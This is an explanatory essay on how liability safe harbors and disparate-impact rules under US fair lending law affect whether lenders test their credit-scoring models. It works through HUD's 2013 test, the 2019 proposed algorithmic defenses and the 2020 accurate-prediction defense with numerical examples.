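# How Liability Safe Harbors for Algorithms Shape What Developers Measure

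## Disparate impact, safe harbors and the decision to test

A liability safe harbor is a rule that frees a party from legal claims if it meets conditions stated in advance. Legislators and regulators write these rules to give businesses certainty, since a firm that meets the conditions does not have to argue in court that it behaved well enough. In the United States, safe harbors and related defenses have become part of a long dispute over algorithms that help decide who gets a loan or an apartment. Federal regulators have proposed, adopted and withdrawn defenses for these algorithms, a court has blocked one of them, and some states have included related provisions in their AI laws. Legislators have also proposed liability shields for companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

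A safe harbor's conditions affect which tests a company runs on its scoring model, as well as who wins a lawsuit. A test costs money, may turn up a problem that is expensive to fix, and leaves a record that an opponent can obtain later. Firms have more reason to test if the safe harbor protects only those that do than if it protects them regardless. Lending is a good place to study this effect because lenders have used scoring models under antidiscrimination law for about fifty years. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), an interview study with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors, describes lenders' compliance programs as probably the longest-running example of algorithmic fairness work in practice.

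### Treatment and impact

The Fair Housing Act (FHA) of 1968 forbids discrimination in home rentals, home sales and mortgage lending. The protected characteristics are race, color, religion, sex, disability, national origin and familial status, which mainly concerns households with children. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 covers every kind of credit, from car loans to credit cards, and its protected characteristics include age. A bank that writes mortgages has to comply with both laws.

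Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. A lender does this if it adds points to white applicants' scores, or if it picks an input because it is a proxy for race, meaning it correlates closely enough with race to stand in for it. Disparate impact is unlawful discrimination through a neutral-looking practice that harms a protected group more than others and lacks sufficient justification, whatever the intent. In one housing case from the 1990s, a mobile home community allowed no more than three people per dwelling. The government argued that the limit excluded families with children at more than four times the rate of families without, and it did not have to show that the owners disliked children.

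Lenders routinely remove protected characteristics and obvious proxies from their scoring models, so most disputes about the models concern the disparate impact of the remaining inputs. Courts have consistently read both statutes to cover disparate impact, although the federal consumer finance regulator removed it from its credit regulation in 2026.

### The burden-shifting test

Suppose a mortgage lender approves or refuses applicants using a scoring model that does not take race as an input. The lender approves 600 of 1,000 white applicants and 420 of 1,000 Black applicants. Its adverse impact ratio (AIR), which is one group's approval rate divided by the rate of the most favored group, is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70.

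That ratio alone does not make the lender liable. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) administers the FHA, and HUD's *Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Discriminatory Effects Standard* (2013) wrote into regulation a test that the department and most federal courts already used. The two sides take turns carrying the burden of proof:

1. The plaintiff must prove that a practice caused, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect. Here the plaintiff would point to the model and its cutoff score.
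2. The lender must then prove that the practice is necessary to achieve one or more of its "substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interests". Limiting defaults is the obvious candidate. The lender needs evidence for this, since the regulation rules out hypothetical or speculative justifications.
3. If the lender succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by proving that another practice could serve the same interests with a less discriminatory effect. Lawyers call that other practice a less discriminatory alternative (LDA).

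For this lender, an LDA might be a second model that predicts default as well as the current one and approves 500 Black applicants instead of 420. An alternative that ignored credit risk would not count, because an LDA has to serve the interest that the lender has proved. Justifying the model by that interest is a defense to a claim of disparate impact but not to a claim of disparate treatment.

HUD adopted this allocation over objections from both sides. Some commenters wanted plaintiffs to carry the burden throughout. Others wanted defendants to prove that no LDA existed, because defendants hold the data and the formulas, and because the burden would push them to consider alternatives before anyone sued. HUD answered that its version spares each side from proving a negative. It said plaintiffs could get what they needed through discovery, the pretrial process in which each side obtains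 the other's documents, including the alternatives a defendant had considered and its reasons for rejecting them. A lender that documents its search for a fairer model is therefore creating records that a plaintiff can request.

In the 2013 rulemaking, a commenter relying on *Wards Cove*, a 1989 Supreme Court employment case, asked HUD to impose liability only where the defendant had known of a less discriminatory alternative (LDA) and rejected it. HUD refused because such a rule would make a firm safer if it never looked for a fairer practice. This reasoning is sound, and it applies to any rule that bases liability on what a firm knows, since such a rule gives the firm a reason not to test.

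Scholars have since argued that HUD left too much of the work with plaintiffs. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) starts from model multiplicity, the finding in computer science that almost any prediction problem has many models that are equally accurate overall but make their mistakes on different people. If a model shows a disparity, an equally accurate model with a smaller one almost certainly exists. Developers already try out many versions of a model, so they can compare disparities at little extra cost, whereas a plaintiff may lack the data, money and modeling pipeline to do so. The paper therefore proposes that developers have a legal duty to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory models. It concedes that a search may yield only a small improvement, and that finding a good alternative can cost more than a firm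 will bear. HUD's regulation contains no such duty and leaves the plaintiff to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

### What the Supreme Court held in 2015

The regulation rested on a reading of the FHA that the Supreme Court did not endorse until *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A nonprofit that helps poor families find homes had sued the Texas agency that distributes federal tax credits to developers of low-income housing, alleging that it granted too many credits in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few in mostly white suburbs. The justices held, five to four, that plaintiffs may bring disparate impact claims under the FHA (SCOTUSblog, *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. The Inclusive Communities Project*). Texas had also asked which burdens of proof should apply, but the Court declined to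 take up that question, as HUD (2023) stressed when it reinstated the 2013 test after an attempt to replace it.

Justice Kennedy's majority opinion included cautions that opponents of disparate impact have relied on ever since. A plaintiff must identify a policy that causes a statistical disparity, not just show that the disparity exists. The Court called for "robust causality" so that defendants are not held liable for disparities they did not create. Otherwise lawful policies create liability only if they are "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers", and courts should not second-guess a choice between two reasonable approaches. HUD (2019) quoted these passages at length when it proposed its defenses for algorithmic models.

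The Court also warned that without safeguards, businesses would protect themselves with numerical quotas, and it asked lower courts to favor race-neutral remedies. This warning is relevant if the example lender learns that its AIR is 0.70. Lowering the cutoff score for Black applicants only would be disparate treatment. Safer repairs change the model for everyone, for instance by dropping an input that adds little accuracy or by choosing a different model of equal accuracy. These repairs take more skill and money than adding a second cutoff.

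The 2013 test was still in the federal code on July 9, 2026, according to *Discriminatory effect prohibited* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulation. It may not remain there much longer. In January of that year HUD (2026) published a proposal on the standard, and the Legal Defense Fund (2026), a civil rights law organization, objected to what it described as a complete rescission. Its argument that repealing a regulation changes neither the FHA nor the Supreme Court's reading of it is hard to dispute, and HUD conceded in the proposal that the Court's ruling binds the agency. Private plaintiffs could still sue after a repeal, though courts might apply different tests. States can also act on their own, and in September 2026 fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance saying they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections in housing and lending,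 according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026).

### Why 80 percent is not a safe harbor

None of this settles how large a gap must be to count as disparate impact. Employment law has a rule of thumb from 1978, when four federal agencies issued joint guidelines on hiring tests. The agencies would generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the most favored group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Lenders adopted the same threshold. The example lender's ratio is 0.70, and to reach 0.80 it would have had to approve 480 Black applicants, 60 more than it did.

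Reaching 0.80 would not make the lender immune from liability, because the four-fifths rule only guided agencies in deciding which gaps deserved attention. Under the same guidelines, smaller differences could also count if they were statistically and practically significant. With 600 approvals in one group of 1,000 and 480 in another, the ratio is exactly 0.80, yet if approval had nothing to do with race, chance would produce a gap that wide less than once in a million times. The rule can also flag gaps that chance could easily explain, such as six approvals out of ten against four out of ten, a ratio of 0.67.

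In 2013 a commenter asked HUD to write a 20 percent threshold into the housing rule. HUD declined, saying that the Fair Housing Act covers too many kinds of practice for a single figure and that whether a disparity suffices depends on the facts. It also refused safe harbors to insurers, lenders and affordable housing programs, reasoning that the test already allowed justified practices and that Congress had written its own exemptions into the statute. When insurers pressed the point, HUD added in 2016 that it could not define an exemption for them precisely enough to avoid case-by-case disputes over its scope.

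### Four forms of legal protection

People often use "safe harbor" for any rule that helps a defendant, but these rules differ in what a firm must prove to be protected.

Under a true safe harbor, a firm has to prove only that it met the stated conditions. If a statute protected any lender with an AIR of 0.80 or more, the lender would show its approval counts and the case would end, even if a much better model had been available. A defendant must raise and prove an affirmative defense, usually by establishing some substantive fact about its conduct. Necessity in HUD's test works much like an affirmative defense, because the lender has to persuade the court that it needs the model and loses on that point if the evidence is evenly balanced. The labels can overlap, since a legislature can write a safe harbor as an affirmative defense with a short list of conditions.

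Under a rebuttable presumption, a court accepts something as true until the other side proves otherwise. If a firm proves a simple fact, such as that it tested its model every year, the court presumes a more contestable one, such as that the firm took reasonable care. The plaintiff can still rebut the presumption with evidence that the tests were shoddy.

An evidentiary privilege protects certain records from use as evidence but does not change the firm's liability. The firm must show that the privilege covers a record and that it has not waived the privilege. Firms typically waive it by disclosing the record or relying on it in their defense. The plaintiff cannot use a privileged record but may prove the same disparity from other evidence, such as loan files. The self-test privilege in US lending law, which covers the results of certain voluntary discrimination tests, is an example.

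### The decision to test

A simple calculation shows how these protections affect a firm's decision to test. Suppose the example lender has not yet calculated its AIR. Let c be the cost of testing, q the probability that a disparity exists, and L the expected liability if it does, accounting for the chance that nobody sues or that the lender wins. Let r be the cost of repairing the model, and k the extra liability from a record showing that the lender knew about the disparity.

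If the lender does not test, its expected cost is q × L. If it tests, it pays c for certain. With probability q it then finds a disparity and takes the cheaper of two courses: repair the model for r, or leave it alone and face L + k. Testing pays when

c + q × min(r, L + k) < q × L.

Suppose c = $0.1 million, q = 0.3, r = $1 million and k = $1 million. If L is $2 million, a lender that tests and finds a disparity will repair it, because the repair costs $1 million and leaving the disparity in place costs L + k = $3 million. The expected cost of testing is $0.1 million + 0.3 × $1 million = $0.4 million, against $0.6 million for not testing, so the lender tests. If L is $0.9 million, testing still costs $0.4 million but not testing costs only $0.27 million, so the lender doesn't test. The lender switches to testing when L passes about $1.33 million, which is the repair cost plus c / q.

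A change in the law can change whether testing is worth its cost to a lender, even if the lender's model and applicants stay the same. If the lender with $2 million at stake gains a defense that succeeds 55 percent of the time whether or not it tested, its expected liability drops to $0.9 million and the test no longer pays for itself. If only lenders that tested can use the defense, not testing costs $0.6 million again, and the lender tests. But if testing alone brought complete protection, the lender would spend $0.1 million on the test, file the results and leave the model unchanged.

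In the two worked cases, k, the extra exposure created by a test record, makes no difference to the decision. Testing can save money only if repair costs less than L, and in that case the lender repairs the model and never faces the extra exposure. The record starts to deter testing when the lender does not know the repair cost beforehand, which is normal, since the test is how it learns what is wrong. Suppose L is $2 million and repair will turn out to cost either $0.5 million or $5 million, with even odds. If the record adds nothing to exposure, the expected cost of testing is $0.475 million, less than the $0.6 million cost of not testing. If k is $1 million, a lender that finds repair would cost $5 million leaves the model as it is and faces $3 million in exposure. The expected cost of testing then rises to $0.625 million and the lender does not test, which is the outcome a privilege for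 test results aims to prevent.

### What the formula leaves out

The 580 Black applicants whom the lender refused before it fixed the model may still have claims, and the test record would help them prove the disparity. The FHA provides for actual damages, punitive damages and penalties, and proof that a firm knew of the disparity and continued anyway can increase an award. For a lender that has long used the same model, k may matter even after a prompt repair.

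Reputation also affects a lender's decision to test. One commenter complained to HUD in 2013 that a lender who successfully defended its credit standards would still have paid for an expensive lawsuit and suffered harm to its reputation. The risk of that harm is a reason to test if an outsider could find the disparity, but a reason not to if the lender's own results could leak.

For banks, the formula's largest omission is probably the examiner, since it considers only whether someone will sue. Financial regulators can routinely inspect a lender's fair lending work without a complaint or suspected violation, and can direct the lender to fix weaknesses in its testing. Participants in the interview study by Black and colleagues described examination as the main driver of compliance work, and everyone interviewed at an institution covered by the lending laws reported a designated fair lending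 unit. Where examiners expect tests, skipping them has its own consequences, so a low L is no longer enough to justify not testing. Credit score vendors fall outside those laws, so the formula's assumption that one company builds the model, pays for the test and answers for the result is often wrong too.

The search can also turn up a better model. A lender that retrains may find creditworthy borrowers whom the old model refused, and the profit from lending to them offsets some of the repair cost. If the repaired model brought in $0.6 million of extra profit, the net repair cost in the example would fall to $0.4 million. Testing would then be cheaper than not testing even at the lower liability of $0.9 million, with an expected cost of $0.22 million against $0.27 million. A lender can learn whether this gain exists only by searching, and a firm that expects bad news from a test may never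 take the gain into account.

Finally, the formula treats testing as a yes-or-no choice with a reliable answer, and counts harm to applicants only to the extent that a court would make the lender pay for it. In practice, lenders choose which groups to compare, which ratio to compute and how many alternative models to try. A rule that rewards "testing" without defining it leaves those choices to the lender, which has the most to lose from an informative result.

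## HUD's 2019 proposal: three defenses for algorithmic models

In August 2019 HUD proposed replacing its 2013 test for disparate impact with a rule that gave defenses to firms whose decisions rely on a model. The proposed § 100.500(c)(2) offered three ways to defeat a claim, and none required the firm to compare approval rates between groups. These defenses never became law. In 2020 HUD instead adopted a defense for accurate predictions, but a federal court blocked that rule before it took effect, as HUD recounted in 2021. The 2019 text still shows what evidence a firm would have needed, and so which tests it would have had reason to run.

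HUD received 1,923 comments when it invited feedback on its disparate impact rule in 2018, and some industry commenters asked for a safe harbor for the complicated models that firms use to assess risk and creditworthiness. In its 2019 proposal, HUD acknowledged that such models can produce discriminatory results but called them an "invaluable tool" for extending credit to underserved communities. It denied that it was creating "a special exemption" and said that courts and firms needed guidance because cases about models are complex. In 2016, HUD had refused insurers a safe harbor, saying it could not define the scope precisely enough. In 2019, it had not yet defined "algorithmic model" and asked commenters whether it should.

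### What a defendant would have had to show

A defendant could win by showing any one of three things:

- **(i) Inputs.** The defendant discloses the model's material inputs and shows that they do not rely in any material part on substitutes or close proxies for protected characteristics. It also shows that the model predicts credit risk or serves a similar valid objective.
- **(ii) Third-party model.** A recognized third party that determines industry standards produces, maintains or distributes the model. The defendant did not determine the inputs or methods, and it uses the model as the third party intended.
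- **(iii) Validation.** An objective and unbiased third party has analyzed the model and found that it is empirically derived, statistically sound and accurate, and that its inputs do not rely on close proxies.

The proposal would also have placed a heavier burden on plaintiffs. Under the 2013 test, a plaintiff starts by proving that a practice has a discriminatory effect. Under the proposal, a plaintiff would first have had to allege facts supporting five elements, including that the practice was "arbitrary, artificial, and unnecessary" to achieve a valid interest. If the lender then produced evidence of a valid interest, such as limiting defaults, the plaintiff would have had to prove that a less discriminatory alternative (LDA) would work equally well without materially greater costs or other burdens.

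HUD wrote the model defenses as ways to show that a plaintiff had failed to allege a case, and it expected defendants to raise them in early motions. A motion to dismiss tests only the complaint, so a lender that needed evidence about its inputs would usually have had to wait for summary judgment, where a court can look at evidence from both sides. Critics' fear that courts would dismiss cases before plaintiffs saw any documents was therefore partly overstated. The wording for cases that survived the early stages mattered more, because it made each defense a "complete defense", so a lender that proved one would win even if the plaintiff had found a better model.

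### Checking the inputs one at a time

HUD described the first defense as a way to take the model apart "piece-by-piece" and show that no factor could have caused the disparity. A lender would list its inputs, check how closely each one tracks race or another protected characteristic, and measure how well the model predicts default, but it would not need to examine approval rates.

An example shows how much this can miss. Suppose the example lender's model adds up five equally weighted inputs that are independent of one another within each group. White applicants average 0.2 standard deviations higher on every input. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the correlation between race and any one input is about 0.10, and race accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation in that input. Few people would call such an input a close proxy. If the lender used one of these inputs alone and approved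 60 percent of white applicants, it would approve 52 percent of Black applicants. The adverse impact ratio (AIR) would be 0.87, above the four-fifths threshold.

The differences add up faster than the random variation does. Across five inputs, the gap in the total is 5 × 0.2 = 1.0 and the standard deviation of the total is √5, or about 2.24, so the groups differ by 1.0 / 2.24 = 0.45 standard deviations on the final score. A cutoff that approves 60 percent of white applicants approves 42 percent of Black applicants, which gives the example lender's AIR of 0.70. With twenty such inputs, the Black approval rate would fall to 26 percent. Real inputs usually overlap, which slows the accumulation. If each pair had a correlation of 0.3, five inputs would give approval rates of 60 percent for white applicants and 48 percent for Black applicants.

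Every input passes, yet each contributes a fifth of the gap. Under the 2013 test, the plaintiff could still win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Suppose the lender could replace two of the five inputs with others that predict default just as well but do not differ between the groups. This would raise the Black approval rate to about 49 percent. The proposed defense would have ended the case without anyone considering that alternative.

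Several commenters also argued that variables can be a strong proxy in combination even if none is a strong proxy alone. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organization, gave the example that many birds are flightless and many live in Antarctica, but a flightless bird in Antarctica is a penguin. *Comments opposing HUD NPRM algorithmic defenses* (2019), by a group of computer scientists, statisticians and civil rights advocates, cited a 2018 study of a predictive policing model by Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson. No single variable in that model was a particularly strong proxy for race, but many of them together were.

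Checking combinations of inputs as well would catch the penguin example but miss the five-input model, whose final score is also a poor guide to race. Guessing each applicant's race from the score alone would be right about 59 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. Because a large gap in approvals can arise without a close proxy anywhere in the model, only comparing outcomes reliably finds it.

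In 2003 Congress ordered a study of the effects of credit scores. The Federal Reserve reported in 2007 that the credit characteristics in the scoring models did not serve as proxies for race, ethnicity or sex, but that scores differed substantially between demographic groups. *Comments opposing HUD NPRM algorithmic defenses* used both findings to argue that HUD was wrong to look at inputs alone. The argument is strong because the Federal Reserve had data on both inputs and outcomes, and the two gave different results.

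### How close is a close proxy?

HUD wrote that a plaintiff could defeat the first defense by showing a flaw in the lender's analysis, for instance that one of the inputs correlates with a protected characteristic. That is much easier to prove than what the proposed regulation required, a substitute or close proxy. In the five-input example, chance would produce a correlation of 0.10 among 2,000 applicants less than once in 100,000 samples. If any real correlation were enough, the plaintiff would win on the first input and almost no credit model could use the defense, but if the correlation had to be close, almost every model without a blatant proxy could use it. HUD did not say how strong the correlation had to be.

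The objectors disagreed about ZIP code. *Comments opposing HUD NPRM algorithmic defenses* described it as a weak proxy for race in isolation, while the AI Now Institute (2019), a research center commenting jointly with a New York University law school center on race and inequality, wrote that one could reasonably consider it a close proxy. Rieke, Koepke and Janardan (2019), writing for the nonprofit Upturn in *Comments to the Department of Housing and Urban Development on Disparate Impact*, expected judges around the country to end up ruling on statistical disputes on which even the experts disagreed.

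The requirement that the model be predictive was similarly loose. The AI Now Institute noted that models for classifying chest X-rays can score 0.98 on a measure of predictive accuracy while models that forecast reoffending score about 0.7, so a court would have little basis for deciding how accurate a credit model must be. HUD said that a defendant would show how each factor advanced a valid objective, but the proposed text required only that the model as a whole be predictive. Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog for the consumer credit industry, welcomed this because lenders would not have to show that every attribute was predictive. The lender in the example could therefore have kept an input that widened the gap and added almost nothing to accuracy.

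In the previous section's example, a lender with $2 million at stake and a 30 percent chance of a disparity would pay $0.1 million to test its approval rates and $1 million to repair any disparity, for an expected cost of $0.4 million. If a review of the inputs costs $0.03 million and gives the lender a defense that succeeds 80 percent of the time, a lender that only reviews its inputs has an expected cost of 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 2 = $0.15 million. Testing its approval rates as well raises the expected cost to $0.25 million, even if the lender leaves any disparity alone and the test record adds nothing to its liability. The defense would therefore give this lender a reason to review its inputs and skip the more informative test of approval rates. A bank whose examiners expect an outcome test would still have to run it.

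### Buying the model from someone else

To use the second defense, a firm would have had to show only that the model's vendor was a recognized standard setter and that the firm had followed the vendor's instructions, so it would not have had to measure anything about the model.

HUD gave two reasons for having plaintiffs challenge the maker of a standard model rather than a firm that uses it. First, the user may not know which factors the model contains or why, and so may be unable to defend it even if a "perfectly rational reason" exists. Second, a successful suit against the maker would remove the disparity from the whole industry, rather than just removing the model from one firm. A plaintiff could still sue a user over its own "unique use or misuse" of the model. A lender's choice of cutoff score might count as such a use, though HUD did not address this.

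The second reason would be persuasive if plaintiffs could sue the model's maker. But the Fair Housing Act (FHA) governs sales, rentals and lending, and vendors usually do none of these. Rieke and colleagues warned of an "accountability black hole", since the act does not clearly cover all model vendors. EFF noted that courts had rarely decided whether a model's maker could be liable for disparate impact, although earlier in 2019 a federal judge in Connecticut had held that a tenant-screening company could be. Suits over purchased models have since tested the question further. EFF also expected vendors to claim trade secrecy, which would let plaintiffs examine a model only under an order that kept its flaws from the public. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2019) adds that rejected applicants generally do not know which model a firm used, so they do not know whom to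 sue.

In its first reason, HUD confuses explaining a model with measuring its results. A lender that cannot inspect a purchased model may be unable to explain why it refuses some applicants, but it knows whom it approved. If it also knows or can estimate applicants' race, it can compute its adverse impact ratio without the vendor's help, whereas the vendor may never see the lender's decisions. The second defense would have released the lender from liability, even though the lender is best placed to find a disparity among its applicants.

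Several commenters predicted that users would then stop examining their models. Rieke and colleagues wrote that firms would have less reason to understand and test the models they commission, and the AI Now Institute made the same objection. EFF added that the defense would protect a user that knew its model was having a discriminatory impact. Nothing in the proposed text contradicted this, since none of the three conditions depended on what the user knew.

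The conditions could even have penalized lenders for fixing a model. A lender that adjusted a purchased model's inputs to reduce a disparity would have been determining those inputs, and a plaintiff could have argued that it no longer qualified for the defense. The safe course was therefore to leave the vendor's model unchanged. In *Comments to the U.S. Department of Housing and Urban Development*, written for three consumer advocacy groups, Battle, Williamson and Jun (2019) similarly expected lenders to prefer off-the-shelf products over developing better and less discriminatory ones. They warned that a protected model with a disparity could spread through an entire industry.

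Rieke and colleagues also wrote that prominent vendors, including the credit-scoring company FICO, already agreed to indemnify their customers, or cover certain losses, because the customers were legally responsible for complying with antidiscrimination law. A customer that can be sued has a reason to test the model, and because it can pass some of the cost to the vendor, the vendor has a reason to test too. If the customer became immune, it would have no losses for the vendor to cover. If the FHA also didn't apply to the vendor, neither company would be liable under the act for the model's disparity.

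Consumer Finance Monitor thought the defense could cover lenders that use the automated underwriting systems of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy many US mortgages. The Mortgage Bankers Association (2019) did not comment on the model defenses, but it supported a separate defense for firms whose discretion a third party materially limits. It wanted lenders to be able to make loans for sale to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac without investigating the effects of the companies' many requirements, over which lenders have little control. Lenders can fairly object to being blamed for those requirements, but the association's position also confirms that they expected to investigate less.

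### Hiring a validator

The third defense came closest to rewarding testing, because it required someone other than the lender to analyze the model. Its value depended on who did the analysis and what they had to look for.

The proposal required an "objective and unbiased neutral third party" but left open who would choose and pay the validator. In practice the defendant would have done both, as Battle and colleagues assumed. A plaintiff could have argued that the validator was not neutral or that its analysis was incomplete or otherwise insufficient. Few firms could have used the defense if being paid by the defendant disqualified a validator, but otherwise a lender could have shopped for a lenient one. The proposal did not require a firm to disclose an earlier unfavorable review, though a plaintiff who reached discovery might have found it.

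The validator had to find that the model came from data, was statistically sound, predicted accurately and had no input that relied on a close proxy. It did not have to compare approval rates, look for an LDA or check accuracy separately for each group, and overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy for one group. *Comments opposing HUD NPRM algorithmic defenses* gave the example of two groups of high school students, one of which hires tutors and takes a college entrance exam several times while the other takes it once. The same score then predicts college performance differently in the two groups, and a model built on everyone's scores will usually work better for the majority.

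HUD borrowed its phrase about empirically derived and statistically sound models from Regulation B, the federal rule implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). Rieke and colleagues pointed out that the phrase has a narrower effect there. A credit scoring system that meets the definition may directly consider an applicant's age, which the act would otherwise forbid, but meeting it does not protect the lender from disparate impact claims. The definition was written for credit, and commenters found no comparable standard for models that screen tenants or target advertisements.

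The AI Now Institute objected that researchers have many conflicting definitions of a fair model and no agreed way to decide which experts can certify one. This is true of fairness audits in general, but it partly misses the weakness of this defense, which is that the validator did not have to apply any definition of fairness to the results.

A validation could also become outdated. Battle and colleagues noted that a firm might alter a certified model or use it for a purpose nobody had validated it for, and that the firm was unlikely to retain the expert after the first evaluation. The proposal set no expiry date for validations and did not require firms to repeat them. A plaintiff could have challenged an old report as incomplete, but only after learning that the model had changed.

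The third defense also suited a firm that wanted to keep its model secret, because the defendant had to show only that a validator had reviewed the material inputs, whereas the first defense required it to provide them. EPIC proposed closing this gap by making any defendant that relied on the second or third defense disclose the model's factors, logic and weights to the plaintiff. It also wanted mandatory independent audits, and it opposed any safe harbor until baseline standards existed. With the weights and a set of applicant files, a plaintiff's expert could have run the model and measured the disparity even if the lender never had, but the plaintiff would still have needed another way to get the files.

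### The clause on protected-group data

A separate provision, proposed § 100.5(d), stated that HUD's fair housing regulations neither require nor encourage firms to collect data on race, sex or other protected characteristics, which outcome tests need. A firm's failure to collect such data would not lead to any "adverse inference", a conclusion that a court draws against a party because of what it failed to produce or preserve. HUD linked the provision to the Supreme Court's warning about racial quotas.

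The first half of the clause changed little on its face, since the regulations already imposed no general duty to collect this data. Under the second half, a landlord who had never recorded applicants' race would not have had to worry that a court would draw an inference from the missing data. But the plaintiff would still have had to prove a significant disparity, with data from another source.

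The clause would have affected mortgage lenders least. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires many of them to report data on applicants, including race, and Battle and colleagues described how plaintiffs have used those public records to document disparities in loan pricing. The act places no equivalent duty on landlords or insurers, and ECOA's rules restrict collecting race data for most other loans.

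Rieke and colleagues argued that the clause could discourage firms from building good tests, and that banks, hospitals, housing providers and employers have long collected or inferred race data to find and correct disparities. They asked HUD to address the subject in a separate proceeding. The clause also fit badly with the first and third defenses, because a firm needs to know or estimate applicants' race to measure whether an input is a close proxy for it. HUD's text allowed courts either to require measurement or to accept a reasoned argument that an input, such as the debt-to-income ratio, is obviously not a proxy. The first reading would have given firms a reason to gather race data, while the second would have let them claim the defense without any data.

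The second defense worked much better with the data clause, from a defendant's point of view. A landlord who bought a standard screening model, followed the vendor's manual and kept no data on race could have had a complete defense without being able to learn that the model was excluding Black applicants at a higher rate.

### The case for the proposal

Supporters mainly argued that the proposal would make enforcement more predictable. In *HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Clarifies Fair Lending Laws* (2019), Naimon and Kotin, two lawyers at a firm that advises lenders, argued that bank regulators had not adjusted their examinations to the Supreme Court's 2015 decision. By their account, examiners started from a statistical gap in denials or prices and presumed discrimination if the lender could not explain it, even when they had not identified a policy that caused the gap. HUD's proposal would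 have required them to name the policy and show the causal link. The Mortgage Bankers Association likewise hoped that the rule would steer examiners toward the Court's standards.

Their complaint has some merit, because the Court did say that a disparity alone is not enough. But the change could have removed a useful pressure on banks to test. Banks compare outcomes between groups partly because examiners do, and an examiner who had to identify the harmful policy first would have had less use for the comparison. Naimon and Kotin, though, expected regulators to keep using statistics to decide which lenders to examine more closely.

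Other industry groups broadly supported the amendments. The American Financial Services Association (2019) filed a favorable comment, and three bank and housing finance groups backed them but suggested some changes, according to The National Law Review's *American Bankers Association, Consumer Bankers Association, and Housing Policy Council Joint Comments* (2019). But the model defenses were less predictable than supporters hoped. Consumer Finance Monitor called them a step in the right direction but asked what counted as a close proxy and whether any scoring product from a large national provider would qualify as an industry standard, which firms would have learned only through litigation.

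The other argument, that models widen access to credit, had evidence behind it. In a 2019 study that both *Comments opposing HUD NPRM algorithmic defenses* and Battle and colleagues cited, Bartlett and colleagues found that algorithmic lenders discriminated about 40 percent less in mortgage pricing than face-to-face lenders. They still charged Latino and Black borrowers 5.3 basis points (0.053 percentage points) more on home purchase loans. The finding is a good reason not to push lenders back to human discretion, but it does not support a defense based on inputs, because the researchers could establish the improvement and the remaining gap only by comparing the interest rates that different groups paid.

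HUD's own enforcement work made the proposal harder to defend. In 2019 the department had charged Facebook with housing discrimination, partly over how its system chose which users saw an advertisement. Rieke and colleagues noted that this delivery could be racially skewed even though Facebook did not collect its users' race, and they doubted that HUD could have made an initial case against the company under the proposed rule.

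Industry support did not last either. Volkova (2020), in *Top-Ranked Lenders Voice Disapproval to Revisions of Disparate Impact*, reported that by July 2020 several mortgage trade associations were asking HUD to withdraw the revision. The Mortgage Bankers Association, which nine months earlier had urged HUD to finish the rule as soon as possible, had changed its position.

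## HUD's 2020 rule: a defense for accurate predictions

HUD published its final rule on September 24, 2020, after reviewing 45,758 comments on the 2019 proposal. It dropped the proposal's three model defenses because it had concluded that they "would likely have been unnecessarily broad in their effect" and thought it premature to write rules specifically for algorithms while the law on them was still developing. Instead it adopted one defense for any practice that predicts an outcome, whether or not an algorithm makes the prediction. Unlike the proposed defenses, this one did not require courts to examine who had built or reviewed a model, or whether its inputs were proxies.

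Under the new § 100.500(d)(2)(i), a defendant had to demonstrate three things:

1. The practice "is intended to predict an occurrence of an outcome".
2. "[T]he prediction represents a valid interest".
3. The predicted outcome "does not or would not have a disparate impact on protected classes", when those classes are "compared to similarly situated individuals not part of the protected class".

The defense failed if the plaintiff showed that "an alternative, less discriminatory policy or practice would result in the same outcome" without materially greater costs or other material burdens for the defendant.

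Under the 2019 text, a firm could have won without any evidence about results, and a plaintiff who found a better model would still have lost. The National Low Income Housing Coalition, an advocacy group, therefore overstated the similarity when its *Memo to Members* called the new text camouflage for the harmful practices that the 2019 defenses had protected.

### From approval rates to default rates

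Under the 2013 test, a plaintiff suing the example lender would start with its adverse impact ratio (AIR) of 0.70. Under the 2020 defense, the lender could respond by showing that its model predicted defaults accurately. Suppose the model predicted that 10 percent of the approved white borrowers and 14 percent of the approved Black borrowers would default. A few years later, 60 of the 600 white borrowers and 59 of the 420 Black borrowers have defaulted, which matches the predictions for both groups. The lender therefore passes, even though it approved 60 percent of white applicants and 42 percent of Black applicants.

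The lender can get these figures while holding everyone to the same standard. Suppose it approves anyone whose predicted risk of default is below 20 percent. Of the white borrowers, 350 have a 5 percent risk and 250 have a 17 percent risk, for an average of 10 percent. Of the Black borrowers, 105 have a 5 percent risk and 315 have a 17 percent risk, for an average of 14 percent.

HUD explained the defense with a slightly different comparison. It reasoned that if a lender held Black applicants to an unnecessarily strict standard, those it approved would default less often than its white borrowers. If they default at least as often, the model was not too strict. The example lender passes this test too, since 14 percent of its Black borrowers default, compared with 10 percent of its white borrowers.

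But the two comparisons can give different results. Suppose the model overstates Black applicants' risk by a third, so that a Black applicant with a true risk of 15 percent is scored at 20 percent and refused. The model predicts that 14 percent of approved Black borrowers will default, but only 10.5 percent do. That is slightly above the white rate of 10 percent, so the lender passes HUD's comparison while refusing Black applicants who are safer than some of the white applicants it approves. Comparing predictions with results in each group reveals the error, because the model predicted 59 defaults among approved Black borrowers and 44 occurred.

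The regulation left "similarly situated" undefined, so it did not settle which comparison counted. The lender in this example would fail if the phrase meant borrowers with the same predicted risk, but pass if it meant all approved borrowers. The regulation also set no minimum amount of data. Among 420 borrowers, chance would produce a gap as large as that between 59 and 44 defaults about one time in 25. A lender with 100 Black borrowers could not distinguish the same error from chance, and might have offered its inconclusive figures as proof of accuracy.

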